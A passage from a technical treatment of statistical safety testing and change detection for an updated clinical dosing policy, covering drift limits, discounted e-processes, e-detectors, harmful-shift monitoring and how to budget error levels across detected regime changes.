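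By the two-worlds argument, no method can give that number without a drift limit. Suppose a candidate's cost is 0.08 throughout in one world, while in the other it rose from 0.08 to 0.09 a month ago. The two worlds differ only in the latest 1,000 episodes, which are too few to change the probability of any test result by more than about 0.43. A valid 99% upper bound must be at least 0.09 in the second world 99% of the time, so it must be at least 0.09 in the stable world more than half the time. Without a drift limit, a certified bound on the current cost can therefore be little tighter than the latest month's data allow.

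Adaptive windows are therefore useful for choosing candidates, where a mistake only wastes a test. The test needs a window length that the operator fixes beforehand and a drift penalty based on an assumed Δ.

### Old data as a prediction

*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* gives a practical warning about windows without a drift penalty. In an experiment with movie ratings in stretches of 60 days, adding even one earlier stretch to the current data made the 95% intervals invalid. The paper's alternative keeps the old data out of the average and uses them to train a model that predicts each patient's cost. The estimate is then

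average predicted cost of the new patients + average of (actual cost − predicted cost) on new data,

with importance weights on the second term if another policy produced the data. If the model predicts 0.06 and the cost is now 0.12, the second term adds the missing 0.06. Because the model is fixed before the new data arrive, drift since then makes the estimate noisier but not biased, so it needs no penalty for the age of the old data.

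The gain depends on how much of the variation the model can predict. In the clinic with 10% high-risk patients, a model given each patient type's harm rate would reduce the variance by only about 6%, since whether a patient comes to harm is mostly chance. Ratings are easier to predict, and the method gave the narrowest valid intervals for them. Those intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they share SPIN's weakness at the tiny error levels of a lifetime schedule. The estimate also describes only the present, so a guarantee about next month still requires a limit on drift.

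### Exponential discounting

Instead of cutting off old data at a fixed age, the operator can give each month λ times the weight of the month after it, with λ between 0 and 1. The effective sample size follows from the variance of a weighted average, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum. For a long record, the weights 1, λ, λ², … add up to 1/(1−λ) and their squares to 1/(1−λ²). The discounted average is therefore as precise as an equally weighted average over

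(1+λ)/(1−λ) months.

Some papers, such as *CHASM* (2026) on change detection, instead define the effective sample size as the sum of the weights, 1/(1−λ). When λ is near 1, this is a little over half the size given by the other convention. Using it in Hoeffding's bound is safe but makes the margin wider than necessary.

The drift penalty depends on the average age of the data. With discount factor λ, the weighted average age is 1/(1−λ) months, counted back from the coming month, so the penalty is Δ/(1−λ). With w = (1+λ)/(1−λ), this penalty equals Δ(w+1)/2 and the sampling error equals that of a w-month window, so discounting has exactly the same margin as a window of w months. A factor of 0.6 gives an effective window of four months, and a factor of 2/3 gives five. In the dosing example, the best factor is about 0.64, and the margin is again 0.036.

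With a discounted average, the operator can store a few running totals instead of an archive of past data. But five months after a jump, a five-month window contains no data from before the jump, while a discounted average with λ = 2/3 still gives those data 13% of the weight. If nothing changes, discounting only makes the estimate worse. *Incremental Roseland* (2026), which updates a summary of a data stream batch by batch, recommends equal weights in that case because forgetting "only discards information".

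An operator who does not know the right discount factor can try several. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) combines forecasts made with different factors, weighting each by its past accuracy. This is the discounted counterpart of an adaptive window, and with either method, past accuracy does not bound the next error.

### Discounted evidence

Evidence can be discounted too. The ordinary e-process multiplies its value by a factor e_t after each episode, for example e_t = 1 + b(0.10 − X_t). With a discount λ per episode, the rule becomes

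M_t = M_{t−1}^λ × e_t, with M_0 = 1.

On the log scale, the test multiplies the old evidence by λ before adding the new evidence. *Black-Mamba* (2026) uses the same recursion, with a measure of surprise in place of log e_t, to decide when a model should adapt to new data. The effect of one unusual observation soon fades, while many small deviations in the same direction accumulate.

The discounted value is a valid measure of evidence at any single date the operator fixes beforehand. If the candidate has been unsafe throughout, the expected value of e_t given the past is at most 1, so the expected value of M_t is at most that of M_{t−1}^λ. Because x^λ is concave when λ is below 1, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected value of M_{t−1}^λ is at most (E[M_{t−1}])^λ. Since M starts at 1, its expected value never exceeds 1, and the chance that M_t is at least 1/α on the chosen date is at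 most α.

This guarantee doesn't hold for all dates at once. In the betting picture, raising the wealth to the power λ pulls it towards 1 from both sides. With λ = 0.9, a wealth of 100 shrinks to 63, which doesn't weaken the guarantee, but a wealth of 0.01 grows to 0.016. The gambler gets part of every loss back and can keep betting for ever, so the unfavourable odds no longer limit how high the wealth ever gets.

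Two things can happen with a fixed threshold. If no factor exceeds B, the log evidence can never exceed

ln(B) × (1 + λ + λ² + …) = ln(B)/(1−λ).

With b = 1, the largest factor in the dosing system is 1.10, so λ = 0.99 caps the log evidence at 9.53, or evidence of about 13,800. Under the schedule δ/(k(k+1)), the threshold exceeds this cap from update 26 onwards, so even a candidate that never harms anyone would fail.

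If the threshold is below the cap, even an unsafe candidate will eventually cross it. A long enough run of harmless episodes lifts the evidence above the threshold from any starting point, and such a run has a positive probability, so an endless stream of episodes will contain one. For example, with a harm rate of exactly 10%, a discount of 0.999, a bet of b = 0.26, a threshold of 20 and 1,000 episodes a month, the chance of at least one false crossing within ten years is roughly 30%, by a standard approximation for such processes. Without discounting, it would be at most 5%, however long the test ran.

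*The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes a similar problem for change detectors that monitor a classifier while it keeps learning. As the classifier adapts to a change, the evidence of it peaks and then fades. For changes smaller than about 0.12, the peak stayed below every threshold that kept false alarms within the allowed limit.

Windowed tests also fail when the operator repeats them without correction, because each new stretch of data adds another chance of a false result. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this in the automated evaluation of language models. On streams without drift, a rolling z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, compared with 3% for an e-process.

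Dividing the error budget among all observations would restore validity but require much more data. In a comparison by Wang and Ramdas, an interval that assigned the level α/(t(t+1)) to the t-th observation needed 880 observations to exclude zero, while their confidence sequence needed 246. Running a windowed or discounted test only on a few planned dates, such as once per update at level δ_k, requires less data than testing at every observation.

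### Versions that stay valid

The recursion itself seems to have no published lifetime guarantee. *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026) loosens the definition of an e-process for a different purpose, to cover sequences of processes that meet the definition only in the limit, as the approximation improves. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that every sequential test with lifetime error level α is equivalent to comparing some e-process with 1/α, so a discounted test with a lifetime guarantee would have to correspond to an e-process.

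One simple repair is to discount gains but not losses, applying the power λ only when M_{t−1} is above 1. The expected wealth then never grows under the null, so Ville's inequality applies again. However, a candidate with a bad past has to win back all its losses. To reduce this problem, the operator can start a new e-process each month and take a weighted sum, with weight 1/(s(s+1)) for the one that starts in month s. The sum is also valid because the weights add up to at most 1. The e-process that starts in month 12 needs 156 times as much evidence as it would alone, which takes about 300 more episodes for a candidate with a cost of 0.05.

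Neither repair changes what a crossing proves, which is only that the candidate was safe at some time. A claim about next month has to use the drift limit. If the candidate's mean cost next month will be above 0.10, its cost i months earlier was above 0.10 − iΔ. The operator can therefore bet against this lower limit for each past month, using the factor

e = 1 + b(0.10 − iΔ − X).

The product of these factors over all months is valid evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate will be unsafe next month, if we evaluate it on one planned date.

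Old data then lose value at a rate set by Δ, so no discount factor is needed. Suppose each episode costs 0 or 1, the candidate's observed average is 0.05 in every month, and Δ = 0.005. With the best bet for each month, the latest month's 1,000 episodes contribute 14.0 to the log evidence. The three months before it contribute 11.5, 9.1 and 7.0, going back in time. The tenth most recent month and all earlier ones contribute zero, because an average cost of 0.05 is no longer below the lowered limit. Next month the limits for all the old data drop by another 0.005, so the operator has to recompute the evidence and test it at a new level.

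### When the schedule outruns the window

In a fixed environment, the growing record makes up for the shrinking levels δ_k. A bounded window does not grow, so eventually a given candidate can no longer pass.

We can calculate that point. Suppose the window is four months, or 4,000 episodes, and the candidate's observed average is 0.05, which is 0.05 below the limit. The drift penalty uses up 0.0125 of this gap and leaves 0.0375 for the sampling error. The candidate passes if

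√( ln(1/δ_k) / 8,000 ) ≤ 0.0375,

which means that ln(1/δ_k) can be at most 11.25. With δ = 0.05 and δ_k = δ/(k(k+1)), this holds up to update 61. With one update a month, a candidate that has half the permitted cost can pass for about five years. If the observed average is 0.07, a gap of 0.03, the calculation leaves ln(1/δ_k) at most 2.45. The first update already needs 3.69, so the candidate never passes.

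The table gives the last update at which a candidate can pass. The second column assumes the operator picks the best window for each row. The last column is for the betting test with drift-adjusted limits, using costs of 0 or 1 and the best bet for each month.

| Observed average | Hoeffding, four months | Hoeffding, best window | Betting, four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61 | 125 | over 200 million |
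| 0.06 | 4 | 4 | about 11,000 |
| 0.07 | none | none | 17 |

The collision is therefore much less serious for a test that uses the low variance of rare costs. The betting column is optimistic, because it assumes that the operator guessed the best bets in advance and could observe the candidate's costs directly. Estimating those costs with importance weights makes the tests harder to pass. With estimates that range up to 5, none of these candidates would pass even the first test under Hoeffding's bound.

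Testing less often does not help much. If each approval has to last three months, the average drift between the data and the service period grows, and the penalty becomes Δ(w+3)/2. With a four-month window, the candidate at 0.05 can then pass only up to update 14, or three and a half years of quarterly tests, compared with five years of monthly tests.

Planning for a finite lifetime helps far more. An operator who commits to 120 monthly updates can give each test the level 0.05/120. With Hoeffding's bound and a four-month window, a candidate passes in any month if its observed average is at most 0.056. Under the unlimited schedule, this threshold starts at 0.066 and falls to 0.048 by update 120. The finite plan, however, uses up its error budget after ten years. Reusing the levels of successful tests, as Tangri and Calliess do, also slows the threshold's decline.

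An operator who wants to keep updating indefinitely, with a bounded window of data and a fixed chance of passing each test, must give up part of the lifetime bound. The operator can replace the bound with an error rate that discounts old mistakes, or can empty the window and renew the error budget when the environment changes. The second option requires a reliable way to detect the change.

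## Detecting that the environment has changed

A change detector reverses the hypotheses of the safety test. Its null hypothesis is that the policy in service is still safe, so evidence against the null is evidence of harm. For the dosing system, the null is that the probability of harm in every episode, given everything that happened before, is at most 0.10. The harm rate can change without violating the null as long as it stays within that limit. The detector monitors the policy that is treating patients, so it uses their actual outcomes and needs no importance weights.

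The reversal also changes the effect of having too little data. In a safety test, a shortage of data keeps an unproven candidate out of use, but in a detector it keeps a harmful policy in use. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the policy is safe. A bound on false alarms only spares the operator needless interruptions. To protect patients, the detector must raise an alarm soon after the change.

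### False alarms and delays

The average run length is the expected number of episodes until an alarm when nothing has changed. The lifetime false-alarm probability is the chance that an alarm ever comes when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of episodes between a change and the alarm.

An average run length of 100,000 episodes corresponds to more than eight years in the dosing system, but it does not limit the lifetime false-alarm probability. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability 1/100,000 in each episode has exactly this average run length. It raises a false alarm within the first year with probability 11%, within 100,000 episodes with probability 63%, and eventually with certainty.

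False alarms can also be concentrated at the start, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows with a coin-flip example. In a version scaled to the dosing system, the detector flips a coin on the first day and raises an alarm in episode 1 on heads and in episode 199,999 on tails. The average run length is again 100,000, but half of all runs end with the first patient. A bound on the lifetime false-alarm probability is much stronger than a bound on the average run length. If the false-alarm probability is at most 5%, at least 95% of runs without a change never raise an alarm, so the average run length is infinite.

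### E-detectors

The simplest detector would be a single e-process that starts on day one. After each episode, it multiplies the evidence by L, where

L = 2 if the patient comes to harm, and L = 8/9 if not.

These factors compare the probability of each outcome at a harm rate of 20% with its probability at 10%. If the true rate is at most 10%, the expected factor is at most 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1, so the evidence is valid. But months with little harm push it far below its starting value. After 12,000 episodes at a harm rate of 5%, the log evidence is about −927. If the rate then jumps to 20%, the log evidence rises by only 0.044 per episode and takes about 21 months to return to zero.

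Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting a new e-process at every episode. They define an e-detector as a process M that starts at 0, is never negative and satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ, as long as nothing has changed. While the expected value of an e-process stays at or below 1, that of an e-detector may grow by 1 per episode.

Two classical recursions fit this definition. The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion adds up the evidence from all starting points, and the CUSUM recursion keeps only the largest:

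Shiryaev–Roberts: M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

CUSUM: M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

| Episode | Outcome | Shiryaev–Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no harm | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | harm | 3.78 | 2.00 |
| 3 | harm | 9.56 | 4.00 |
| 4 | no harm | 9.38 | 3.56 |
| 5 | no harm | 9.23 | 3.16 |

During a long stretch without harm, the first recursion settles at 8 and the second at 0.89. Neither can fall any lower, so a harm-free record no longer delays the alarm.

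To see that the Shiryaev–Roberts sum is an e-detector, take the e-process that starts at episode j. It contributes to M_τ only if τ is at least j, and its expected contribution is then at most 1. Adding over all starting points gives

E[M_τ] ≤ P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + P(τ ≥ 3) + … = E[τ].

The CUSUM value is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts value, so it satisfies the inequality too.

Let N be the first episode in which M reaches a threshold A and triggers an alarm. If an alarm is certain to come eventually, M_N is at least A, and the inequality gives A ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N]. If the alarm may never come, E[N] is infinite. The average run length, E[N], is therefore at least A in both cases.

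The bound on early alarms follows from stopping at N or at a fixed episode m, whichever comes first. M has reached A by then whenever N ≤ m, so

A × P(N ≤ m) ≤ E[M at that time] ≤ E[min(N, m)] ≤ m,

and therefore P(N ≤ m) ≤ m/A. With A = 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 12%. The coin-flip detector violates this bound in its first episode.

The proof does not require independent episodes or a constant harm rate. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version because at the same threshold it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM does. An operator who knows the safe distribution well can lower the CUSUM threshold instead.

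They applied the method to eight seasons of score differences for the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The null hypothesis was that the team loses by at least one point on average, and the average run length was at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The only assumption about the spread of the data was that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. The alarm came in early 2015, during the first season after the star player LeBron James returned.

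### Restarted tests and intervals

Restarting is older than e-processes. In 1971, Lorden proposed starting a new sequential test at level α with every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test rejects. The average run length of this scheme is at least 1/α. Similarly, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, start a new confidence sequence at every episode and raise an alarm when no single value lies in all the intervals.

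If the mean has not changed, the alarm can sound only when at least one confidence sequence has missed it, which each does with probability at most α. The number of sequences that have missed the mean so far, multiplied by 1/α, is an e-detector. It reaches 1/α no later than the alarm, so the average run length is at least 1/α.

This scheme does not require the operator to know the old harm rate, and it detects changes in either direction, including a fall from 8% to 4%. An operator who cares only about violations of the limit can also require the common value to lie between 0 and 0.10. An early change is hard to detect because the intervals are still wide. For a shift of 0.10 and α = 0.00001, the delay bound of Shekhar and Ramdas applies only to changes after about 130,000 episodes, though the method may detect much earlier changes.

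Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, take each possible constant harm rate and add up the evidence against it from all starting points. They raise an alarm when even the smallest of these sums reaches A, because no constant rate then explains the data. The average run length is again at least A, and the chance of a false alarm by episode m is at most m/A.

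### What the universality results settle

The 2026 paper on universality identifies exactly which guarantee an e-detector gives. For any rule σ that decides when to stop watching, even one that depends on the data,

P(N ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/A.

An operator can therefore watch longer when the early data look worrying and still keep the guarantee. Ramdas proves that, conversely, every alarm rule with this guarantee raises its alarm when some e-detector first reaches A. The proof uses a process that is 0 before the alarm and A from then on. Its expected value at any stopping time τ is A × P(N ≤ τ), which the guarantee limits to E[τ]. An operator who wants this guarantee can thus consider only e-detectors without missing any rule that provides it. The process in the proof doesn't help in designing an e-detector, because it stays at 0 until the alarm.

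More detectors meet a weaker guarantee. For A = 100,000, a detector that picks its alarm time uniformly at random between episodes 1 and 100,000 meets the bound m/A at every fixed m, but its average run length is only about 50,000. The coin-flip detector has the required average run length but violates the bound on early alarms.

Dropping the bound on early alarms can speed up detection at the start. Ramdas compares rules with an average run length of 100 for normally distributed data. A rule with a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation has a 39% chance of detecting an immediate shift of one standard deviation at once, compared with at most 9.2% for an e-detector. However, its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8.

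A later paper, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026), characterizes which changes a detector can find when observations are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. A detector that satisfies the m/A bound and has a delay proportional to ln A exists exactly when there is a countable list of events such that each harmful distribution makes at least one of them more probable than any safe distribution does. In the dosing system, the list needs only one event, harm to a single patient. Every harm rate above 10% is therefore detectable, but the delay grows without limit as the rate approaches 10%.

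### How long the alarm takes

Suppose the harm rate jumps from 10% to q and the detector uses the factors for q. The log evidence then grows on average by

K = q ln(q/0.10) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.90)

per episode, and the delay is about ln(A)/K. For A = 100,000, ln A is 11.5. At q = 20%, K is 0.0444 and the delay is about 260 episodes, or eight days. At q = 12%, K is 0.0021 and the delay is about 5,500 episodes, or five and a half months. These are leading terms. The full bound of Shin and colleagues, which allows for chance variation in the evidence, gives 314 and 6,480 episodes.

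The smaller change does more harm before the alarm. In 260 episodes at 20%, about 26 more patients come to harm than would at the limit, compared with 110 more in 5,500 episodes at 12%. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess over the limit, so halving the excess about doubles the total extra harm. If the clinic's mean cost is a harm rate, the referrals that raised it from 0.07 to 0.11 would go undetected for about 21,000 episodes, or 21 months, with some 210 extra cases of harm.

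A detector that looks for any change would be much faster here. If a long record has established that the old rate was 7%, the evidence against 7% reaches 100,000 after about 1,100 episodes at 11%. But it would also raise an alarm when the rate rises from 3% to 7%, even though 7% is still safe.

The operator does not know q in advance. If the harm rate rises to 12% but the factors are those for 20%, the evidence shrinks on average after the change, and an alarm can occur only by chance. Shin and colleagues solve this by averaging several e-detectors with different factors; the average is also an e-detector. An equal mixture of the detectors for 12% and 20% has a delay of about 5,800 episodes when the rate rises to 12% and about 275 when it rises to 20%, only slightly longer than with the right guess.

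Gradual drift delays the alarm as well. If the harm rate passes 10% and keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, the detector with the factors for 12% raises an alarm after almost seven months. By then the rate is above 13%, and about 110 more patients have come to harm than if it had stayed at the 10% limit. Expiry dates would have forced a retest much earlier if the operator had assumed the right drift limit, so a detector is most useful when the assumed limit is wrong.

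### The price of a lifetime guarantee

To bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator can give the e-process that starts in episode n a weight w_n instead of 1. The recursion becomes

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + w_n).

If the weights add up to at most 1, the sum is a valid e-process, as with the monthly restarts of a safety test, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Shekhar and Ramdas divide the error level among their confidence sequences in the same proportions, with w_n = 6/(π²n²).

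The drawback is that a late start has a tiny weight. An e-process that starts after 100,000 episodes must therefore grow by a factor of about 330 billion to reach the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. When the harm rate rises to 20%, this growth takes about 600 episodes instead of 260. Every tenfold increase in elapsed time adds another 104 episodes, so the delay grows with the logarithm of elapsed time, without limit.

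Saha and Ramdas reduce the penalty with weights that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/(n(1 + ln n)²). Planning for a finite number of episodes reduces it further. Over ten years, or m = 120,000 episodes, a threshold of A = 2.4 million keeps the false-alarm probability at or below m/A = 5%.

| Guarantee | Growth needed | Delay, 10% to 20% | Delay, 10% to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run length of at least 100,000 | 100,000 | 260 | 5,500 |
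| At most 5% false alarms in ten years | 2.4 million | 330 | 7,000 |
| At most 5% ever, slower weights, change after 100,000 episodes | 530 million | 450 | 9,600 |
| At most 5% ever, weights 6/(π²n²), change after 100,000 episodes | 330 billion | 600 | 12,600 |

A lifetime guarantee limits the probability that a detector looking for any change ever raises a false alarm. A stream that has had the new harm rate from the beginning contains no change, so the detector must, with probability at least 95%, never raise an alarm on it. Saha and Ramdas point out that putting a finite amount of pre-change data before this stream cannot reduce the probability of no alarm to zero. The expected detection delay is therefore infinite, and a bound on the delay can hold only with high probability.

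### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Many changes in the data are harmless. For example, the clinic may see more patients from another town, and the policy may treat them just as well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs. Before deployment, they use labelled data to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate. After deployment, they use a confidence sequence to compute a lower bound on the running average of the error rate. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance that the user chooses. If the error levels of the two bounds add up to α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. With the right kind of confidence sequence, this holds even if the error rate keeps drifting.

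In a simulation of drift, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the rise in errors. In another experiment, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a network that reads handwritten digits clean images and images with several kinds of distortion, in 50 runs each. Only moving the digit to a different position consistently triggered the alarm, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In a third experiment, a model output sets of possible labels for photographs. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often.

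These experiments support the case for monitoring errors, since the size of a visible change was a poor guide to its harm. But the distorted images were all present from the start of monitoring, which favors a test of the running average. After a good year, the running average responds slowly to a change, and so does the test. If the harm rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 12,000 episodes, an alarm at the 10% limit takes more than 6,000 further episodes, compared with about 260 for an e-detector. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that restarting their test by Lorden's method turns it into a change detector, but this replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length.

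The test also requires the true outcomes. If harm from a drug shows up only after three months, the alarm comes at least three months after the change.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with predictions from a second model, trained to predict the first model's errors. On labelled data, they choose a cutoff for the predicted error so that most cases above it have large actual errors. After deployment, they track the share of cases above the cutoff and raise an alarm when it has risen by more than chance explains. The second model only has to rank most large errors above most small ones, not predict the size of each.

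A wrong flag is a case above the cutoff whose true error is small. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, up to any point in time, the average share of wrong flags is no higher than in the labelled data. The operator cannot check this without outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues report that realistic shifts violate the assumption only slightly.

Tests on four tables of data, such as house prices and bicycle rentals, created shifts by withholding certain groups from training and adding them back later. The method found 83% of the harmful shifts, in which the model had become worse, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, found 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second model was a weak predictor throughout. On US census data, models trained on one state in 2014 were tested on data from other states and years. The method found 48% of the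 harmful shifts, and under 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version found 1% of the harmful shifts.

Methods that monitor only the inputs cannot detect some harmful changes. Suppose the same kinds of patients keep arriving but begin to build up tolerance to the drug. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than if nothing had changed.

### When the policy changes what the operator sees

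Monitoring true outcomes can also miss harm, because a new policy can change which outcomes are recorded. Suppose the clinic detects harm through a blood test after treatment. The old policy ordered this test for every patient, but the new one orders it for a random half. If the true harm rate rises to 16%, the recorded rate is only 8%. That is within the limit, so the null hypothesis is true of the data the detector receives, and the detector correctly raises no alarm. The record also understates harm when patients drop out because the new policy treats them badly.

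More data from the same record would not help. The operator needs some outcomes collected independently of the policy, such as blood tests for a random 10% of patients, and runs the detector only on these audited patients. In the universality paper, Ramdas shows that the false-alarm bound can count collected samples instead of elapsed time, even if the sampling schedule adapts to earlier data. A threshold of 10,000 audited patients therefore corresponds to an average run length of 100,000 patients overall. When the harm rate rises from 10% to 20%, the alarm takes about 210 audited patients, or about 2,100 patients in total. That is eight times as long as with complete records, and about 210 more patients are harmed than at the 10% limit. Adding the policy's own blood tests could safely shorten the delay only if the operator knew how the policy chooses whom to test.

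## Resetting the error budget after a detected change

After an alarm, the operator of the dosing system can reset the evidence and the error budget. Resetting the evidence means that later safety tests use only data from after the alarm. Resetting the error budget means that the next test runs at the same level as the system's first test.

Discarding the evidence collected before an alarm preserves the lifetime bound but leaves less data for the next test. A test that starts from an empty record at level δ_k approves an unsafe candidate with probability at most δ_k, whether or not the alarm was correct. If the alarm comes just before update 13, a test on the next month's 1,000 episodes has a margin of 0.064. If the alarm was false, pooling all 13 months of data would have allowed a margin of 0.018.

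Renewing the budget narrows the margin but weakens the guarantee. The level of the next test rises from 0.00027 to 0.025, and its margin falls from 0.064 to 0.043. Without renewal, the operator would need about 2,200 episodes to reach the same margin, so keeping the lifetime bound requires a little over a month of extra data.

### A fresh budget for each regime

If every regime gets its own δ = 0.05, the probability of approving an unsafe policy is at most 0.05 in each regime. Ten changes make eleven regimes, and the union bound on the probability of at least one failure is 0.55. If each regime used its whole budget and the failures were independent, that probability would be 0.43. The union bound reaches 1 at the 20th regime and is uninformative from then on.

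This account suits people concerned with only one regime, such as a patient who needs treatment this year or a hospital that reviews the whole system after each change, but not a regulator who has licensed the system for its lifetime.

*Conformance as a Distribution* simulates a system that has to be certified again 24 times, either with a fresh level of 0.05 each time or with a level that halves each time. Each certification examines 400 cases, and the failure rate must be below 5%. In each round, the system has a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise, its failure rate is exactly 5%. With the fresh level, 23.1% of the simulated histories contained at least one false certification, and 93.8% of the acceptable systems passed. Halving the level reduced false certifications to 1.0% of histories, but only 21.1% of acceptable systems passed, and almost none did after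 the 15th round.

Much of that loss comes from halving the error budget. In the same setup, the schedule δ/(k(k+1)) would pass about 35% of acceptable systems. Larger audits would recover most of the remaining loss. At round 24, tripling the audit to 1,200 cases would raise the chance of passing an acceptable system from 19% to over 90%.

Renewal also gives operators an incentive to declare changes too readily. An operator whose candidates keep failing at update 121, where the margin on one month's data is 0.079, can reduce the margin to 0.043 by declaring a change. *Conformance as a Distribution* describes a related trick, where a firm splits one deployment into many to get a new budget for each. It proposes a single budget for the whole firm, which the firm divides among its deployments as it likes. This works only if the regulator knows which firm is behind each deployment.

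### One budget for all regimes

The operator can instead divide δ among the regimes. Regime r gets δ/(r(r+1)), and its k-th test gets 1/(k(k+1)) of that share. The test levels add up to at most δ, so the lifetime bound holds however many changes occur.

The ordinary schedule δ/(k(k+1)) also keeps the lifetime bound, without treating regimes separately. Dividing the budget by regime puts more of it at the start of each regime, when data are scarcest. With one change a year and monthly updates, the first test of the eleventh regime has a level of 0.00019 and a margin of 0.065, compared with a margin of 0.079 under the ordinary schedule. By the end of that regime, the two schedules give nearly the same level.

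Later regimes still get less, and false alarms make this worse because each one uses up a regime's share. If a detector raises three false alarms for every real change, the eleventh real regime is counted as the 41st, and its budget is about 13 times smaller than it would be without false alarms. Tangri and Calliess avoid some of this by passing the level of a successful test on to the next one. When every candidate passes, the level tends to about 0.65 of the total budget instead of shrinking to zero. After a change, however, candidates are likely to fail more often, so the operator recovers less.

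*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) applies a summed error budget to specifications (formal statements of what a system must do over time) that an AI revises after drift. The lifetime guarantee covers every revision that goes into use, but the paper notes that this does not mean the regime is still valid at that point.

### Levels tied to the restart time

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, budget the errors of the detector instead of those of the safety test. Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC), compares the average before and after every possible split of the data since the last restart. It raises an alarm when the largest difference, scaled by its noise, exceeds a threshold, and then starts again. If the last restart was at observation r, the chance of a false alarm before the next change is at most

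α_r = 6α/(π²r²).

These levels add up to at most α over all r. Restart times only increase, so the algorithm uses each r at most once, and the expected number of false alarms over the system's lifetime is at most α. Every other alarm corresponds to a different real change. With S changes, the restarts therefore divide the lifetime into at most S + 1 + α blocks in expectation.

This result limits how often an operator renews the budget, but it does not bound unsafe approvals. If every block gets a fresh δ, and each test is valid given everything that happened before its block, the expected number of blocks with an unsafe approval is at most δ(S + 1 + α). For ten changes and δ = α = 0.05, this bound is 0.55. An operator who knows from other sources that there will be at most ten changes can give each block 0.05/11.05 = 0.0045 and keep a lifetime bound of 0.05. The table shows the first test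 of the eleventh regime after ten years of monthly updates.

| Account | Level | Margin on 1,000 episodes | Probability of any unsafe approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh 0.05 in each regime | 0.025 | 0.043 | at most 0.55 over eleven regimes |
| Equal shares, at most ten changes | 0.0023 | 0.055 | at most 0.05 if the cap holds |
| Summed over regimes | 0.00019 | 0.065 | at most 0.05 |
| Ordinary schedule, no renewal | 0.0000034 | 0.079 | at most 0.05 |

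Equal shares suit an operator who can count the possible causes of change, such as planned switches of a laboratory test. Under gradual drift, every month brings a change, so a cap on S is of little use. The detector must also monitor a stream that policy updates do not affect. If the operator replaces a policy that has a cost of 0.08 with one that has a cost of 0.05, the patients' average cost changes even if the environment does not. Data from patients who always receive the baseline policy would be a suitable stream.

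A detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if nothing changes, so it cannot meet the bound on false alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, therefore propose letting the allowed error grow in proportion to the expected monitoring time.

For a system with a planned life of ten years, the difference is modest. An e-detector with a threshold of 100,000 that restarts after every alarm raises at most 1.2 false alarms on average in ten years without a change. Adding 1.2 blocks to the eleven raises the bound under a fresh budget from 0.55 to 0.61. ATC has a stronger guarantee but is slower to raise an alarm. After 12,000 episodes at a harm rate of 10%, it needs roughly 1,950 further episodes to detect a rise to 20%, compared with about 260 for an e-detector designed for that rise. ATC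 is slower partly because it estimates the old rate from the data and assumes the largest noise that costs between 0 and 1 can have.

### Harm outside every account

All these accounts count only unsafe approvals, so they omit the harm done between a change and its detection. If the harm rate jumped from 10% to 20% ten times, about 260 more patients in total would be harmed before the e-detector responded than under a policy at the limit, even if every approval was correct.

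Some changes never trigger an alarm. ATC's evidence for a change depends on the amount of data from both before and after it, and the amount from before stays fixed however long the new regime lasts. For example, the clinic's referrals raised the mean cost from 0.07 to 0.11. If this change happens after the first 12,000 episodes, the expected evidence never reaches ATC's threshold with α = 0.05, because the threshold keeps rising. Only chance fluctuations could then trigger an alarm.

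Gafni and colleagues deliberately accept such misses because they measure performance by the total squared error in tracking the mean, and missing a small or brief change adds little to it. When the means lie in a bounded range, ATC's total error over T observations grows at most like σ²(S + 1) ln T, where σ is the noise level. This is close to the best that any method can achieve. Minimizing total squared error is sensible for forecasting demand, one of their examples. For the clinic, missing a rise from 0.07 to 0.11 causes only a small estimation error, but the rise crosses the safety limit.

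### Old data in the new regime

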